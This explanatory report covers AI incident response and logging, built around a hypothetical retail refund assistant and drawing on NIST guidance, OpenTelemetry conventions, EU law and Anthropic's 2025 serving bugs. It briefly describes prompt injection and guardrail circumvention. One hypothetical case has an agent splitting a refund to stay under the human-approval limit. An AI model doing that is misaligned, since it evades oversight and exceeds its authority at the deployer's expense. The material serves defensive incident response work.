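# How AI failures differ from ordinary system failures, and what auditing and incident response must add

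## What security processes assume about a failure, and where AI systems differ

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing and investigating events that harm or threaten a system or people, repairing the damage, and learning from what happened. Security teams developed it to deal with break-ins, malicious software and outages. Many teams keep playbooks, which are written procedures for one kind of incident that set out who does what, in what order and with what authority. An AI incident is an attack on an AI system, or an event in which the system's use or malfunction causes harm. Some AI incidents resemble a break-in or an outage. Others involve neither, such as when a chatbot gives customers wrong answers for weeks while every server runs normally.

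Practitioners disagree about how well existing procedures cover AI failures. The answer depends on what those procedures assume about a failure and on how the parts of an AI system work together.

### A refund assistant and its parts

A hypothetical online retailer has a customer-service assistant that answers 20,000 questions a day. For each question, the software searches the retailer's policy documents, sends the question and the most relevant passages to a language model, and returns the model's reply. The assistant can also issue refunds, which makes it an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The provider is the company that developed the model and runs it on its own servers.

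The model builds each reply piece by piece, drawing each one from a range of likely options. It can generate a rule that does not exist, misinterpret a question, or call the refund tool for a customer who has no claim. Its accuracy can also fall through drift, a change over time in the questions customers ask or in the right answers to them. For example, the retailer might start selling furniture, leading customers to ask about collection instead of postage.

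Before every conversation, the software sends the model a system prompt, a page of standing instructions from the retailer's staff. An employee who edits one line to shorten replies may also change replies on subjects the line doesn't mention. Retrieved documents can cause failures too. If the index still holds last year's returns policy, a model that reads it correctly will give a wrong answer. A document from outside the company may also contain text that an attacker planted there.

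The tools look up orders and pay out money. A refund tool can carry out a request exactly and still do damage if its permissions are wider than the job needs. Guardrails are filters or rules outside the model that block or change inputs, outputs or actions. They can let a bad refund through or block a fair complaint. The provider's servers can slow down, stop, or send the retailer's traffic to a different version of the model, even when the retailer has changed nothing.

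### The incident response cycle and the IT audit

Much of the vocabulary of incident response comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces NIST's guidance from SP 800-3 in 1991 through the first SP 800-61 in 2004 and its second revision in 2012 to the current third revision, SP 800-61r3, published in April 2025. The 2004 guide helped organisations set up an incident response function they did not yet have, while the 2025 revision treats incident response as part of an organisation's whole security strategy.

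The 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed lessons back into preparation. Incidents were then fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the cycle because incidents had become frequent and recovery often took weeks or months. It follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk, which sorts the work into six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which at the retailer means deciding who may switch off the refund tool, listing the systems that depend on it, and capping the size of a refund. Detect, Respond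 and Recover cover the incident itself. An Improvement category collects lessons from all six at any time, so a team can act on them before recovery is over.

In the 2025 edition, Nelson and colleagues also leave out most of the step-by-step instructions because they think techniques change too fast for a static publication. Organisations write these instructions themselves, often as playbooks. Nelson and colleagues also let organisations choose another life cycle, and the four phases remain in everyday use.

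SP 800-61r3 takes its definition of "incident" from a US statute. The term covers any event that unlawfully damages, or is about to damage, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or of the system that holds it. Security specialists call these three properties the triad. Confidentiality fails when the assistant shows one customer another's address, integrity when an intruder alters the refund records, and availability when the service goes down. The statute also covers violations of law, security policies and procedures, and acceptable use policies, so a lawyer could argue that a misleading reply about consumer rights is an incident. However, all seven examples in SP 800-61r3 describe what an attacker does, from flooding a service with requests to stealing credentials.

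An IT audit is an independent examination of whether an organisation's controls over its information systems exist and work. The auditor starts from a set of criteria, such as the security management standard ISO/IEC 27001, and collects evidence, including access lists, backup tests and records of past incidents. In a typical test, the auditor picks 25 software changes from the past year and checks that each has an approval and a passed test on file. To draw a conclusion about the whole year from those records, the auditor assumes, usually without stating it, that software that passed its test in March behaves the same way in October.

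### Five working assumptions

Incident responders share that idea. A post on Microsoft's security blog describes the traditional routine as replaying what happened along a known code path, where the same input produces the same bad output each time, then finding the defect and patching it. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article by Deloitte consultants for the Cloud Security Alliance, lists deterministic behaviour, patchable vulnerabilities and evidence in familiar places, such as system logs and disk images, among the traditional assumptions. These assumptions come more from practice than from written rules, and they have worked well because most server faults fit them.

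Suppose the retailer's engineers release a new version of the refund service that crashes on every order with a discount code. In another month, suppose an employee shortens the assistant's system prompt. After the change, one in 200 of the assistant's replies gives a customer with faulty goods the 30-day deadline for unwanted goods instead of the correct 60 days, which adds up to 100 wrong replies a day.

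| Working assumption | Server fault: refunds crash on discounted orders | Assistant failure: wrong deadline in one reply out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is visible | Error counts jump and an alert reaches the engineer on duty within minutes | Every request completes normally; a customer's complaint may be the first sign |
| The same input gives the same result | Any discounted order reproduces the crash | The same question usually brings the right answer |
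| A defect has a location | One line of the new release | The shorter prompt, two similar policy passages and the model's choice of words combine to produce the error |
| A patch needs one test | A discounted order goes through and the team closes the case | One right answer proves little; staff must measure an error rate and check other subjects for side effects |
| Harm means a breach or an outage | Refunds stop until the repair | No data leaks and no service stops, but customers lose money the retailer owed them |

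The wrong deadline is a case of silent degradation, in which a system's outputs get worse without triggering an error, crash or alert. It also involves non-determinism, which means that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. An employee who tried ten random questions from the day's traffic would have about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Attacks on the assistant can be just as hard to notice. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that when someone tricks a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network records an ordinary request with a success code. The attack is visible only in the meaning of the text, which ordinary security monitoring does not examine. Microsoft warns that if a team's incident categories cover only the triad, staff will file harmful answers under "other" and lose track of them.

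### Attacks on AI, and misuse or malfunction of AI

NIST took up these problems at a workshop on 14 May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026) opened it with *AI Incident Management*, which proposed two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, an adversary compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Their examples include prompt injection (text that an attacker writes so that the model treats it as an instruction), theft of the model, data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in training data), and compromise of the machines that run the model. In an AI-induced incident, the use or failure of an AI system causes harm without any such compromise. This category includes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help create a biological weapon. It also includes malfunctions: invented facts, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and operational failures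 in critical infrastructure.

The categories matter because NIST planned to update security practice for attacks but to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Raunak and Cihon said those recommendations would focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety". Guidance with that emphasis would be of little use to a retailer that misstates its refund deadline to 100 customers a day, although the harm to those customers fits the wider working definition.

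The categories also overlap. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, presented at the same workshop, McGregor (2026) drew on the public AI Incident Database to propose three groups: security incidents, misuse (intentional harm) and accidents (unintentional harm). McGregor added that misuse becomes a security matter once guardrails exist, because a user who gets a hosted model to serve a request its operator never meant it to serve has defeated a control. On that view, a customer who persuades the refund assistant to exceed its payment limit has carried out an attack, even without technical skill. McGregor also notes that companies cooperate on security flaws but have reason to keep records of accidents private, because those records can become evidence in a product liability case.

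*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued in October 2026, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits set by its operator. The agencies say that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

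Unauthorised payments are among the agencies' examples, and the refund assistant shows how much their classification depends on evidence. Three customers each receive $80 they were not owed, and the payment ledger shows the same entry for all three. The first customer hid an instruction in a message, which is an attack. The second was paid because the model misread an order date, which is a malfunction. For the third, the assistant split a large refund into smaller ones that stayed under the limit for human approval, though nobody had told it to. That would be a control incident if the sums were significant.

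The agencies' papers from this period use "SI", short for "super intelligence", where others write "AI". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies still used "AI". AI developers usually keep "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the agencies' term doesn't imply such abilities and would cover systems as ordinary as a refund chatbot.

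Raunak and Cihon had asked the workshop whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. NIST published its account of the discussion, Internal Report 8621, in November. According to the summary in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers gaps that more than 400 participants saw in both preparedness and response. Its areas for future work reflect those gaps: monitoring and evidence collection, information sharing about incidents, resources to help model developers prepare, and a clearer division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users. The report also lists an update of SP 800-61, which NIST had revised only nineteen months earlier.

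### How much of this is new

Ordinary software has broken all five assumptions. The best-known British case is Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system for Post Office branches. From 1999 it showed shortfalls in the accounts of branch managers who had taken nothing, and courts later convicted more than 900 people in cases that rested on its figures. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create such shortfalls. Horizon had suffered no breach, and the branches stayed open.

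Hardware can fail just as quietly. In 2021 Google engineers reported finding a few processor cores in every several thousand machines that sometimes calculated wrongly without raising an error. Engineers at Facebook traced missing files to a single core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. Timing bugs cause irregular failures. On 14 August 2003 two processes in an Ohio electricity company's alarm software tried to change the same data at the same instant, and the alarms stopped. Operators worked for more than an hour without knowing the alarms had failed, and the blackout that followed reached about 50 million people. The software's makers needed weeks to find the fault.

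Ordinary software failures can also cause harm at machine speed. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, goes further and argues that most real AI failures originate outside the model. Vardhan blames stale or missing data, requests that go to the wrong model version, overloaded machines and slow rollback procedures, all of which engineers know how to look for. Vardhan appeals to post-incident analyses "across the industry" but cites none and gives no counts, so "most" is an experienced engineer's opinion. The examples are plausible, but they also show that an ordinary fault can be hard to detect. When a change in a data format silently spoils a model's inputs, the fault has a specific location, yet its only outward sign may be worse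 answers, which the retailer's server alarms were not built to detect.

Those who stress the difference still propose fairly conservative remedies. Meghnagi and colleagues argue that the incident response playbook fails for AI systems, but advise organisations to extend it in phases over 90 days rather than rebuild it. Microsoft keeps clear command, early containment and a low threshold for raising the alarm. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) presents its framework for AI malfunctions as an extension of existing incident response.

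The abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) show that speakers at the May workshop disagreed only narrowly about how far incident response must change for AI. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services maintained that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline", but granted that every phase of the cycle needs rethinking. James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike argued that traditional methods were never designed for AI infrastructure, which is short-lived and often keeps no logs. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, rejected both the view that AI is just IT and the view that responders should start over. Lambros argued that the old cycle still applies, but that each phase has one weakness that agents make worse. Warning signs move into the model's reasoning. Containment has to limit what an agent may do, rather than cut off part of a network. Recovery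 must produce evidence for governance as well as a repair, and investigators can do little unless someone recorded the conditions of the run beforehand. All three work for companies that sell in this market, so they have a reason to call for preparation, but no obvious reason to favour one side of the argument.

The evidence suggests that on several points AI systems differ from conventional software only in degree. Horizon and the Ohio alarms show that any software can fail silently and irregularly, and that people can suffer serious harm without a breach. Such failures were rare enough in conventional systems that teams could treat them as exceptions, but they are part of normal operation for a system that writes free text 20,000 times a day.

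Other differences are in kind. An engineer who suspects an error in a branch account balance or a multiplication can check it against the one correct answer. Most of the assistant's replies have no such standard. Two replies can differ in every word and both be acceptable, and an accurate reply can still mislead by leaving something out, so somebody has to judge them. Some of the assistant's output can still be checked exactly, such as the amount of a refund, which a few lines of ordinary code can verify.

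The collision in the Ohio software was a mistake that engineers could remove once they had found it, but a language model's output varies because of the way it normally produces text. A repair can make a wrong answer rarer, but the team can seldom show that it will never return. No programmer wrote the rule that the model followed when it gave the wrong deadline. If the cause is an old document in the index, staff can delete it, as Vardhan would expect. But if the cause is something the model learned in training, there is no line of code to correct, and the retailer cannot inspect the provider's model.

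Prompt injection closely resembles an older attack on databases, in which intruders typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, and developers have found no equally reliable way to keep them apart. Guardrails catch many attempts, but the retailer still has to plan for an attack that succeeds while every component works as intended.

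## What to record so that an AI failure can be reconstructed

An investigator who wants to know why the assistant paid a refund has to rely on what the retailer's software stored at the time, because the same question may get a different reply the next day, staff may have rebuilt the policy index, and the provider may have retired the model. The retailer therefore has to decide before any incident which details to keep, for how long, and who may read them.

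### What ordinary logs show about a wrong refund

Suppose that on 20 November 2026 a customer asks to return a pair of unwanted boots. The retailer's policy allows returns within 30 days of the order. The customer ordered the boots on 11 April, more than seven months earlier, but the assistant refunds the $80.

Microsoft points out that traditional security monitoring covers network traffic, logins, file changes and running processes. For this refund, the network log shows an encrypted exchange with the provider's server that ended in a success code. The login log shows the customer signing in with the right password and the assistant's own account connecting to the payment system. No file changed and no unfamiliar program ran. The payment ledger has a normal entry for $80.

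These entries would look the same if the customer had hidden an instruction in the message, or if the index had contained the wrong deadline. They help rule out a stolen password or an intruder on the server, but investigators need the text that passed between the customer, the index, the model and the tools to explain the refund.

Some response teams now collect that text as routine evidence. In June, Microsoft (2026) released a playbook for determining what data an AI interaction involved and whether the activity looks like normal use, a policy violation or an attack. The playbook covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. A company whose assistant runs elsewhere has to design its own record.

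### The fields of a trace

That record is a trace, which links everything that happened in one interaction, from the customer's message to the last tool result. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, lists twelve attributes to log in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). They include the text of the prompt and the reply, the model version, the retrieved documents, the tool calls, and an identifier that links records from different systems. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, adds the version of the system prompt and whether a person approved each tool call.

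Neither list includes the version of the document index, changes to the assistant's memory, or the sampling settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. Records for the refund assistant need all three. The table gives a full trace for the boots case, assuming the assistant keeps short notes about each customer between conversations.

| Field | Entry for the boots refund | Question for the investigator |
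|---|---|---|
| Trace ID and time | T-118204, 20 November 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:02:19 | Which entries in the payment and login logs belong to this interaction? |
| User input | "I don't want these boots any more. Refund please, order 7731." | Did the customer report a fault, or plant an instruction? |
| System prompt version | SP-42, in use since 9 November | Which standing instructions applied, and had anyone just edited them? |
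| Retrieved passages | Returns policy, section 2 (unwanted goods, 30 days from order) and section 3 (faulty goods, 60 days) | Did the model receive the right rule? |
| Index version | PI-310, built 18 November | Were those passages up to date? |
| Model version | Requested: "large". Reported by the provider: "large-2026-10-14" | Which model answered? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no fixed seed, at most 800 tokens | How much should the output vary if someone runs the trace again? |
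| First tool call | Look up order 7731. Result: boots, $80, ordered 04/11/2026 | What facts did the model receive? |
| Second tool call | Refund $80 on order 7731. Result: paid, payment 55019 | What did the agent do, and did it succeed? |
| Raw output | "You ordered the boots on 4 November, so you are within the 30 days. I have refunded $80." | What did the model write before any filter changed it? |
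| Guardrail decisions | Injection filter: allow. Refund no larger than order value: allow. Privacy filter: remove order details | Which controls ran, and what did each one do? |
| Reply delivered | "I have refunded $80." | What did the customer see? |
| Memory change | Note added: "boots ordered 4 November 2026" | Could the error affect a later conversation? |
| Human approval | None; refunds up to $100 don't require it | Did a person see the request, and who? |
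| Acting identity | Account "refund-agent", limit $100, acting for customer 20417 | Whose permissions did the payment use? |

The retailer's order system writes the month first, so 04/11/2026 means 11 April. The model's raw output gives the date as 4 November, 16 days before the conversation. A model's stated reasoning is incomplete evidence of why it acted, but the misread date is a likely cause. Engineers can test this by replaying the trace with the month spelled out.

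Removing one field can spoil the analysis. Without the result of the first tool call, nobody could tell whether the model misread a correct date or the order database supplied a wrong one. Without the raw output, the investigator would have only the delivered reply, from which the privacy filter had cut the sentence that revealed the mistake. CoSAI recommends keeping raw output because a rerun may not reproduce it. Engineers also need the memory entry to complete the repair. If they fix the date format but leave the entry in place, the assistant may rely on the wrong date again.

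The software should store the customer's message exactly as it arrived, because attackers can hide instructions in characters that don't appear on screen. A version label such as "SP-42" is useless if staff overwrite the old prompt each time they edit it, so the retailer has to keep every version of the prompt and the index. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends logging changes to guardrails, permissions and connected data sources. If those entries include who made each change and when, an investigator can see which changes came just before a problem started.

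### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI give fields standard names, so that products from different companies can read the same trace. A trace is made up of spans, each of which is the timed record of one operation. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one span for the agent's whole task contains a span for each call to the model and each use of a tool. The boots refund would have at least three model calls, one to request the order lookup, one to request the payment and one to write the reply.

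The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* covers much of the table above. It has fields for the user's messages, the system instructions, the retrieved documents with their relevance scores, the sampling settings, the model's output, and the arguments and results of tool calls. It also distinguishes the model requested from the model that answered. But it includes a prompt's name without its version, and a data source without the version of the index. It also has no fields for guardrail decisions, human approvals, memory changes or the account whose permissions the agent used.

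The retailer can add custom fields for these, though other companies' tools may not be able to interpret them. A proposal under discussion on GitHub would fill one of the gaps with a standard field that records whether a detection system allowed an operation, blocked it, gave a warning or asked a person to decide. In the meantime, suppliers define their own records. NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, for example, describes the spans that its NeMo Guardrails software produces.

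The default settings are a bigger problem than the missing fields. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the operator switches them on, because the text is often sensitive and large. A retailer that installed the standard tools and changed nothing would learn how long the model took, how many tokens (pieces of text) it processed, and that it called a refund tool, which is hardly more than the network log would show about the boots.

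An operator who wants the text can write it directly into the spans, though OpenTelemetry considers this best suited to settings such as test environments. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the span. The separate store can then have stricter access rules than the performance data, which engineers need every day.

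The conventions are still in development and had no official release as of 21 August, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026), a software vendor's blog post. OpenTelemetry has already renamed the fields for token counts and the provider, and has withdrawn two older fields for prompts and completions. An investigator searching six months of traces could therefore miss data stored under an old field name, unless each trace includes the version of the conventions it follows.

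### How much to keep

Storage is cheap for a system of this size. If an average trace takes 50 KB, 20,000 interactions a day produce 1 GB daily, or about 183 GB in six months. Basic cloud storage commonly costs two to three US cents per gigabyte a month, so storing all six months of traces would cost around $5 a month. Monitoring services that make every word searchable charge considerably more. Longer tasks also raise the cost, since at 5 MB per interaction the same traffic would fill 18.3 TB.

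Many monitoring teams keep only a sample of traces. With a 1% sample, the retailer would keep 200 traces a day, including about one of the 100 daily wrong refund deadlines from the earlier example. Over several weeks, this is enough to estimate the error rate roughly, but the retailer couldn't identify most of the customers it misinformed. When one of them complains, there is a 99% chance that the trace wasn't kept. Some systems also keep the trace of every request that ended in an error, but this doesn't help with wrong answers that completed normally.

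A better compromise is to sample the performance data but keep the text of every interaction. OpenTelemetry allows for this by recommending that any function that uploads text to a separate store run whether or not the software keeps the span.

Another way to store less is to keep hashes instead of full texts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but the text can't be calculated from the code. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing a hash, together with the time, user and model, where full prompts are too sensitive. This works well for system prompts and policy documents, since the retailer has copies to compare, but badly for customers' messages. If a message contained a hidden instruction, its hash would show only that some message had arrived, and even a customer's own copy wouldn't match if it differed by one space. Hashing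 also protects short messages poorly, because anyone who guesses the text can confirm it by hashing the guess.

### Making logs tamper-evident

An intruder may want to erase evidence, and so may an employee who raised the refund limit by mistake. The retailer can make such changes visible with a hash chain. For each new entry, the software calculates a hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

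h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

H is the hash function. If somebody alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the entire log could recalculate every hash from entry 500 onwards, so the retailer should regularly send the latest hash somewhere its own administrators cannot alter it, such as an outside timestamping service. Write-once storage also protects against deletion by blocking all changes until a set date.

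The account the agent runs under should not have permission to edit or delete log entries. Having separate software record the tool calls is safer still, because a complete log then doesn't depend on the agent to report them. A hash chain reveals changes to existing entries but not events the software never recorded, so auditors also test logs for completeness.

Privacy law can require the retailer to delete a customer's messages, which would break the chain in a tamper-evident log. The usual solution is to put only hashes in the chain and keep the text elsewhere. When the retailer deletes the text, the hash remains and the rest of the chain can still be verified. To stop people from recovering a short message from its hash by guessing, the software adds a random value to each text before hashing it, and deletes that value along with the text.

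### Privacy against evidence

Customers tell the assistant their addresses, money troubles and sometimes medical conditions. Stored conversations can leak in a breach, or employees can read them without a good reason. Minimal logging protects customers from both, but it also removes the evidence of what the assistant told them. Microsoft advises organisations to settle this conflict before an incident, because time pressure won't make the decision easier.

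*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that practitioners struggle with the same privacy problem. Some monitoring tools expose less user data by showing only summaries of many conversations, which can reveal a trend but cannot explain a particular refund. Even with names removed, timestamps and details of an agent's activities can be enough to identify the user, according to research on agents cited in the report.

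The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. The retailer can combine several options within those limits.

Redaction means that software masks sensitive details before storing the text. The retailer should mask card numbers, which have almost no value as evidence. But broader rules can remove details an investigator needs. A filter that masked every date would have removed 04/11/2026 from the boots trace, the date that explained the failure. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code keeps conversations linked, although the GDPR still treats the result as personal data if someone holds the key.

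With short retention, the retailer deletes everything after, say, 30 days unless someone places a legal hold, an order to stop deleting records relevant to a dispute or investigation. This works for problems that people notice quickly. But if the wrong-deadline error runs for 50 days before anyone spots it, the traces from the first 20 days are gone, and the retailer can no longer identify about 2,000 customers who received a wrong answer. A hold should begin with the first credible report, before containment measures alter the evidence.

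Sealed access keeps the full text but encrypts it. Engineers routinely see timings and error counts, but opening a conversation requires an incident number and approval from two people, perhaps one from security and one from the privacy team. The system logs every opening. Sealed access preserves the most evidence, but the text still exists, so thieves could steal it along with the key, and a court could order the retailer to hand it over.

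For the refund assistant, sealed access with masked card numbers seems the best choice, since its errors trigger no alert and are often discovered late. Customers have 60 days to return faulty goods, and card networks commonly allow about 120 days to dispute a payment, so a complaint may arrive some six months after the sale, which makes six months a sensible period for keeping the text. For a chatbot that discusses users' mental health and makes no payments, the harm from a leak could easily outweigh the value of old transcripts, so short retention would be easier to defend.

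### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, or to monitoring the system in use. The article specifies exact contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not specify whether logs must include retrieved passages or guardrail decisions.

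Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override them.

None of the three duties applies in December 2026. They were due to begin in August for many systems, but the European Union postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Holistic AI's *Article 113* has the current dates, but compliance guides written before July may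 still give the old ones.

Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rules probably won't apply to the refund assistant, because Annex III doesn't list ordinary customer service. The assistant would probably count as high-risk if the retailer let it decide which customers could buy on credit.

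The amended Act also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, order companies under its direct supervision to keep any data it needs to assess their compliance. The postponement doesn't cover this power. A company that deletes traces automatically therefore needs a reliable way to stop the deletion at short notice.

### Evidence that only the provider holds

A deployer that rents its model can log everything it sends and receives, but very little of what happens in between. CoSAI assigns the model and the servers that run it to the provider, and prompts, application filters and incident detection to the company using the model. Each holds the evidence for its own part. The retailer can't see the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), which of the provider's servers handled a request, or what hidden instructions and filters the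 provider applied.

Even the model version in the trace is only a name that the provider reports. The provider could change the serving software or move some customers to different hardware without changing that name. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider named in a trace may not be the company that supplied the model, because some services pass requests on to others.

The retailer can close part of this gap by contract:

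| What the retailer cannot record | What to demand |
|---|---|
| Whether the weights have changed | A dated name for each version, and a promise never to change the weights under an existing name |
| Updates to hidden instructions, filters or serving software | Advance notice of planned changes, and a dated list of all changes afterwards |
| Which servers and settings handled a request | An ID for every request, with routing records kept for at least as long as the retailer keeps its traces |
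| The provider's own copies of inputs and outputs | A written retention period, and a duty to preserve named records within one working day of a request |
| Faults that the provider discovers itself | Prompt notice with start and end times, and the IDs of the retailer's affected requests |

A small retailer may have to accept a large provider's standard terms, but it can compare providers on these points before choosing one. It could also run an openly published model on its own servers. It would then hold the weights and routing records itself, but would have to secure and maintain the whole system.

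Rao and colleagues note that a provider's activity logs may contain personal data it cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also block disclosure. The retailer should therefore limit its demands to records of its own requests. Some deployers ask providers to store no conversations, which protects customers but leaves the provider with no text to produce after an incident. If the retailer does this, its own trace will be the only record of what the model received and wrote.

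## Detecting a fall in quality that raises no error

To notice silent degradation, somebody has to compare the quality of the assistant's answers with a baseline, the normal level measured earlier. A complete set of traces is not enough, because recording them doesn't alert anyone when the answers get worse.

### Causes of silent degradation and the signs they leave

At least seven causes can make the assistant's answers worse without an error. They leave different signs, which help staff decide where to look.

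When customers' questions change, for example after the retailer starts selling furniture, the mix of subjects shifts. The relevance scores of the retrieved passages often fall too, because the index contains little that matches the new questions.

The right answers can change while the questions stay the same. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 to 45 days, replies that give the 30-day limit become wrong. The messages and replies look the same as before, so the only sign is a mismatch between the replies and the current policy. Researchers usually call this change in the right answers concept drift, and a change in the questions data drift. In 2022 Vela and colleagues reported that 91% of the combinations of model and dataset they tested became less accurate over time. They studied small predictive models without retraining them, so the figure can't be applied to a chatbot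 that looks up current documents.

Those documents can be out of date or damaged. A nightly job that rebuilds the index may fail for two weeks, or a conversion program may swap two columns in a table of postage prices. The replies then agree with the retrieved passages, but the passages are wrong. The errors cluster in one subject and often start with a particular version of the index.

An update to the provider's model tends to affect many subjects at once. Replies may become longer or shorter the same day accuracy falls, and the model version in the traces may change. An edit to the system prompt causes a similar sudden change, but the date matches an entry in the retailer's change log.

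Serving bugs are faults in the software and machines that run the model. They often affect only some requests, so one customer gets nonsense while another gets a good answer to the same question. The bad replies may share a server or a type of chip, which only the provider can see.

The assistant's own output can also become its input. Suppose support staff save its best replies as help articles, which are then added to the index. One wrong reply becomes a source for many more. The error rate rises slowly, the same phrases keep appearing, and the retrieved passages include text that no employee wrote. Labelling every document with its author makes such text easy to find.

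A sudden drop in quality usually means that someone changed something, whereas a slow decline suggests that the assistant's own output or outside conditions have gradually changed. This distinction is less useful when several changes overlap.

### Anthropic's three serving bugs in 2025

Several changes overlapped at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three serving bugs.

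| Bug | What went wrong | Requests affected | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August; Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own services by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words likely, such as Thai characters in an English reply | No share published | 25 to 28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
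| Word-selection fault | A compiler bug could make the software drop the most likely next word | No share published; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error shows how a small average can hide a large problem. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and the share of misrouted requests began to rise and peaked two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered a user was likely to receive that user's follow-up messages too. Some people therefore had a run of bad replies while most had none. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds saw far less of the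 error, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's.

The word-selection fault had a longer history. Before it draws each token, a language model calculates a probability for every candidate. On Google's TPU chips, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The bug's behaviour could also change when debugging tools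 were switched on.

Before these releases, Anthropic ran benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tried each release on a small group of users first, but none of these checks caught the decline. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss the damage. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints varied by platform and model, and seemed to reflect random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with a routine traffic change made the same day.

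Users' reports eventually led Anthropic to open an investigation in late August. An early status notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, listed the fault in Opus 4.1 as lasting 56.5 hours, but this was only part of an episode that went on for weeks. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had countermeasures in place for all the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September after several more days of monitoring.

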